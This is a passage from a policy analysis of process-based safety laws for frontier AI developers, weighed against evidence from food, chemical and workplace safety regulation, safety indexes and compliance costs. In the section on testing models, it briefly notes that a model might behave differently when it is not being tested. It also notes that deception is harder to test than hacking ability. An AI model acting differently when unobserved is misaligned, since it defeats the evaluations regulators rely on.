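AI only partly fits the rest of the theory. The technology changes fast, but there are few frontier developers, whereas the main US chemical-safety rule covers more than 25,000 sites. Coglianese and Lazer think advance approval of plans costs too much when a regulator has too many sites for its budget. Canada approved fish processors' safety plans in advance, while the American agency, which had less money, didn't. A regulator overseeing ten developers could read every safety framework closely, so AI officials have less excuse than food inspectors for not reviewing a plan.

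What the law has to require depends on what companies would do anyway.

| Does planning pay for the company? | Does carrying out the plan pay? | What the law must require |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing; voluntary guidelines are enough |
| No | Yes | Planning |
| Yes | No | Carrying out the plan |
| No | No | Both |

Coglianese and Lazer think the case in the last row is probably the most common, and frontier AI seems to fit it. Alder gains something from a safe model, but others would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe, and a safeguard that delays a launch can be very expensive for Alder.

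A law that enforces safety plans without requiring good ones can make safety worse by discouraging companies from looking for problems. Suppose a safety review has a 10 percent chance of finding an improvement worth $1 million to the company. The review is then worth $100,000 on average. Suppose it also has a 10 percent chance of finding a fix that helps only the public, and the government would make the company spend $2 million on it. The review now loses the company $100,000 on average, so the company is better off skipping it. The same incentive leads developers to write vague frameworks under SB 53.

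Coglianese and Lazer also argue that if officials can't measure the harm or say which technology would prevent it, they will probably struggle to recognise good management too, however the rules are drafted.

### Food plants, chemical works and oil platforms

In the late 1990s, the United States began requiring meat and poultry plants to write food-safety plans. Each plant had to find the points in its process where it could remove a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level, set a limit for each, and keep records. Salmonella in the meat that inspectors sampled then fell by about 10 to 60 percent, depending on the product. Illness from seven kinds of bacteria fell by 23 percent between 1996 and 2001.

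These figures have no comparison group, so other changes in farming or cooking could explain some of the improvement. The new rules also set limits for Salmonella and E. coli, so part of the improvement may be due to these limits on results rather than to the process requirements.

Many of the safety plans were poor. Officials reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth in 2000 and 2001 and found significant violations at 44, nearly always because the plant's list of hazards was incomplete. The meat may have become cleaner because even an incomplete plan helps, or because of something other than the planning. The early data can't show which explanation is right.

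Seafood inspectors visited each processor about once a year and looked at one product line. About half the time that line wasn't running, so they could only read the paperwork. An AI examiner who arrives after the tests are over can also only read the paperwork.

The evidence on chemical accidents is weaker. Damage claims in the industry fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1997, but the workplace rule on chemical processes dates from 1992 and its environmental counterpart from 1996, so neither existed for the first half of that period.

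The industries most relevant to frontier AI are also the hardest to study, because the disasters that their safety rules are meant to prevent are rare. Britain required a safety case for every offshore installation after a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in 1988. If such a disaster would happen once every 20 years on average and the rule halved that rate, the chance of a decade without one would rise from 61 to 78 percent. A decade without a disaster would therefore be only slight evidence that the rule works. Airlines' safety management systems are hard to evaluate for the same reason, since fatal crashes are so rare. Researchers can count smaller failures instead, but a company can reduce those without getting any better at preventing a large one. A company can also have good safety paperwork and poor safety practices, as the Boeing panel found.

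### Planning laws for toxic chemicals

Pollution is easier to study, because manufacturing plants pollute every year and have to report how much they release. Fourteen American states adopted planning laws for toxic chemicals in the 1990s. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared plants under these laws with plants elsewhere, using data on just over 31,000 plants. Those that had to plan made larger cuts, in pounds, to their toxic releases and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source.

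This is the best evidence that a duty to plan can itself reduce harm. The comparison accounts for nationwide trends, unlike the food figures. It can't rule out that the 14 states differed in some other way, such as having more active environmental groups.

A Massachusetts law shows how process rules can work without requiring reductions. Plants had to look for ways to use fewer toxic chemicals but were free to ignore what they found. About 80 percent of those surveyed said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified. Using less of a chemical often saves money, so the law mainly had to make managers look. An AI developer that looks for dangers is less likely to find savings and may find a reason to delay its best product.

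The Massachusetts data may also overstate the decline in releases, because plants had to report a chemical only above a certain quantity. A plant that dropped just below the limit disappeared from the data even though it was still polluting. Stavins and Miller report that this could explain up to 40 percent of the apparent decline. Sorting plants into four groups from cleanest to dirtiest could put a plant in the wrong group 45 percent of the time.

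AI incident reports will have the same flaw. If the number of critical safety incidents that Alder reports falls from four to one, its models may have become safer, or its lawyers may have become better at arguing that events fall just short of the definition.

Bui and Kapon (2011), in *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, studied a wider mix of state pollution-prevention programmes. These offered technical advice, seminars, grants and awards, and some charged reporting fees or penalised plants that didn't report. Across nearly 6,500 plants that reported every year from 1988 to 2003, the programmes cut average annual releases by 11 to 15 percent. Few of these measures required a plan, so the figure is only a rough guide to what a planning law might achieve. The sample also leaves out plants that closed or stopped reporting.

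They also found that advice spread within an industry, so plants learned from programmes in other states. Fees and penalties changed releases only of chemicals that regulators could monitor easily. If fines work the same way for AI, they will push developers to focus on risks that regulators can measure, such as hacking ability, and less on deception, which is harder to test.

Bui and Kapon also list studies that found no effect. Earlier researchers disagreed even about single programmes. Two studies of a federal scheme in which companies volunteered to reduce 17 priority chemicals found significant reductions, and two didn't. Companies that volunteer may already have been improving, so simple comparisons between AI developers that sign a code and those that don't are unreliable.

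### Workplace safety plans and inspections

California has had a rule similar to SB 53 for ordinary employers since 1991. It requires them to keep a written injury-prevention programme, tell employees about risks, survey the workplace, fix hazards, train staff and investigate injuries. RAND, a policy institute, evaluated the rule, and lead author John Mendeloff called its safety effects "real, but not very large", according to Insurance Journal (2012).

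Inspectors cited employers under California's Injury and Illness Prevention Program (IIPP) rule in about a quarter of all inspections, more often than under any other state workplace standard. But they often checked only whether the employer had a written programme. When they cited an employer for breaking one of the rule's specific duties, such as training, its injury rate fell by at least 20 percent over the next two years, according to Safety+Health's *California's IIPP reduces injuries among cited employers*. Only 5 percent of inspections led to these more specific citations, so the researchers couldn't determine the rule's effect on the state as a whole.

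The 20 percent figure may overstate the benefit. Inspectors chose whom to cite, and if they tended to visit after an unusually bad year, some of the cited employers would have improved anyway.

RAND's advice would cost little to adopt for AI. Insurance Journal (2012) reports that RAND's researchers wanted inspectors to ask why the employer's safety programme hadn't prevented each injury. A regulator could ask Alder the same question about its framework after every incident. Learning that the framework didn't cover the incident would be useful, because somebody could then fix the framework.

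Random inspections give clearer evidence. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 California workplaces that officials had randomly picked for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not picked. Levine (2012) told a congressional committee that the inspected workplaces had 9 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no loss of jobs, sales or creditworthiness.

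The same team later studied a federal inspection lottery covering 13,251 particularly dangerous workplaces. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* reports a much smaller effect. Being chosen for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3 percent over about four years. A difference at least that large would appear about 7 percent of the time if inspections did nothing, which is just above the usual cutoff of 5 percent. If the effect is real, inspections still prevent injuries cheaply, since each one cost the agency about $3,400 and prevented 0.8 injuries, or roughly $4,250 per injury prevented.

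Both experiments tested whether inspections make workplaces safer, not whether a duty to plan does. Inspections seem to help modestly. Together with the RAND findings, these results make a fairly good case for adding inspections to the state AI laws, but they give little reason to expect much from a published document that nobody checks.

| Evidence | What carries over to AI | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|
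| Food-safety plans | Companies write incomplete plans when few officials can judge them | Known bacteria and a laboratory test for each |
| Toxic-chemical planning laws | Some companies act on what they find, even without an order | Thousands of plants, a substance to weigh and savings from using less of it |
| California's injury-prevention rule | Checking that a document exists achieves little | Hazards that inspectors have seen many times |
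| Random workplace inspections | Checks can improve safety without visible harm to business | Injuries common enough to count, and a large uninspected group |

### What the grades of AI developers measure

Several groups grade AI companies, mostly on the basis of what the companies publish. The best-known assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Its July edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to whistleblower protection. Seven outside experts gave letter grades in the areas they knew, with no fixed weights for the indicators. The institute averaged their grades within each area and then averaged the areas.

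Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Meta received a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-. xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral received failing grades.

Two other projects reached similar conclusions, according to CSIS. The Midas Project, the watchdog that accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, tracks how well companies keep their Seoul commitments. It gave Anthropic a B- and the other leading laboratories a C or worse. SaferAI, a research group, rates published frameworks on how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risk. The best company scored 34 percent. The three projects' findings are not independent, because the Index uses SaferAI's indicators in its section on frameworks and all three rely heavily on the same public documents.

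The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify individual company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful, which is the main weakness of its assessment. Only five of the nine companies answered its survey.

Some indicators in the AI Safety Index have little to do with how safe a company's models are. The institute gives companies credit for completing its survey and for endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. Both count towards the information-sharing grade, which is a sixth of the total. xAI scored 0.65 overall, just short of the 0.7 needed for a D-. Raising its information-sharing grade from a D to a C would have added about 0.17, enough to turn its F into a D- without any change to its models. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) rightly warns buyers that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in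 use.

Publishing more safety documents has some value because outsiders can challenge a published test, and the company may find its own mistakes while writing it up. But a document is evidence of safety only if somebody checks it against what the company does.

#### Before and after SB 53

The Index also allows a rough before-and-after comparison, because its previous edition came out in the winter of 2025, around the time SB 53 took effect. Among the five American-owned companies, Meta's overall grade has since risen, Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's have stayed the same, and OpenAI's and xAI's have fallen. The grades of two of the three Chinese companies also fell. These changes don't show that the law made developers safer in its first five months.

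The institute's grades don't show whether process rules worked. The summer edition added indicators for safety incidents and military work, and a new expert joined the panel, so a company's grade could change even if its conduct didn't. Mistral's last place is also weak evidence against European regulation, because the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, two months before the European Commission could enforce the rules.

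The reviewers' comments on frameworks are more informative than the grades. As the American and European deadlines approached, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks, but these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. This is roughly what one would expect from laws that require companies to describe their practices. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reports that four of the five companies weakened their earlier pledges to pause over the same period.

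#### Testing the models instead

*New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that a new tracker of model behaviour found large differences in how leading models act as agents, with freely downloadable models doing worst. The Index gives each company a single overall grade, so it can't show such differences between two models from the same company.

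A regulator could repeat this kind of measurement on every new model, which makes it a better starting point for judging a law than counting pages. However, a model might behave differently when it isn't being tested.

### What the rules cost

A rule can reduce harm and still cost more than it is worth. Coglianese and Lazer make this distinction and note that the food-safety rules imposed significant costs for planning, new equipment and new staff.

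Basic paperwork is probably a small expense for a frontier developer. Suppose a full compliance programme takes 20 people at $400,000 each, or $8 million a year. That would be 0.04 percent of revenue for Alder, which earns $20 billion, and 27 percent for Birch, which earns $30 million. A cost that barely grows with company size favours the largest companies, so the argument that safety rules entrench them is right on this point.

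The state laws largely avoid the problem by reserving the expensive duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. An $8 million programme would take 1.6 percent of revenue at that threshold. The cost of training a frontier model is also a far higher barrier than any paperwork. Cedar spent $1.2 billion on its model, so the same programme would have added less than 1 percent to that cost.

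Birch has a stronger complaint about the EU, whose presumption of systemic risk has no revenue threshold. The EU could address this by scaling the paperwork to company size while keeping the tests that depend on what the model can do. Exempting Birch completely would be harder to defend, because its model is as capable as one that Alder sold a year earlier.

Process rules may also hurt small firms that audit AI companies. Illinois puts duties on auditors as well as developers, and CSIS worries that the threat of penalties could discourage independent researchers from evaluating models at all. If only large accounting firms can accept that risk, the rule will entrench them in AI auditing.

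Delaying a major model by a month would cost Alder $100 million, over 12 times the yearly cost of its compliance team. The state laws set no waiting period, so any delay would come from tests that Alder has promised to run. The European code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days, about a month, though some of that time can overlap with other work before the launch. If a test finds a serious fault, the rule is meant to delay the launch.

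### A study that could start now

The duties in the state laws start at different times between January 2026 and January 2028, which usually helps researchers. Bennear could use differences between states because each factory is in only one state. But Alder will probably use one framework in all three states, so comparing California with Illinois would mean comparing the same company under the same framework.

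Researchers could follow each company over time by collecting every version of its framework since 2024, removing the names and dates, and having reviewers count the numerical thresholds, named tests and conditions for stopping. If New York's requirement for detail works, the counts should rise around January 2027, when its law takes effect. Developers below the revenue threshold could serve as a comparison. To see whether anything changed besides the text, the researchers would run a fixed set of behaviour tests on each new model and ask the states how long companies took to detect and report incidents.

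A before-and-after comparison would be worth doing, but the evidence would be weak. Companies tend to change their frameworks before a deadline, which makes it unclear when the "after" period starts. The attack on Hugging Face, the lawsuits that followed, the White House's demands in October and the EU's new powers all came within six months, and any of them could explain an improvement in 2027. A stricter reporting rule should also increase the number of known incidents at first, even if the models are getting safer.

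The small number of developers is the hardest limitation to overcome. According to CSIS, public estimates in May 2026 put only three models, from two companies, above 10²⁶ FLOP. The true figure is probably higher, since companies often keep their computation secret, but it is still small. Suppose there are six developers and a new duty applies to three of them. There are 20 ways to choose three companies out of six, so even if all three improved more than every one of the others, chance alone would produce that result one time in 20. The federal inspection study covered more than 13,000 workplaces, and its results were still not quite conclusive.

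A regulator could learn more from six companies by choosing at random what to examine. With five areas of risk at each company, there would be 30 combinations of company and risk. Examiners could inspect 15 of them closely one year and compare all 30 the next. Illinois might try this from 2028 by randomly selecting the parts of each framework that auditors check in most depth. The 30 results wouldn't be fully independent, because one careless chief executive can affect all five areas at a company. The study would measure broken promises and weak safeguards, because even if the law worked very well, there would be too few catastrophes to count.
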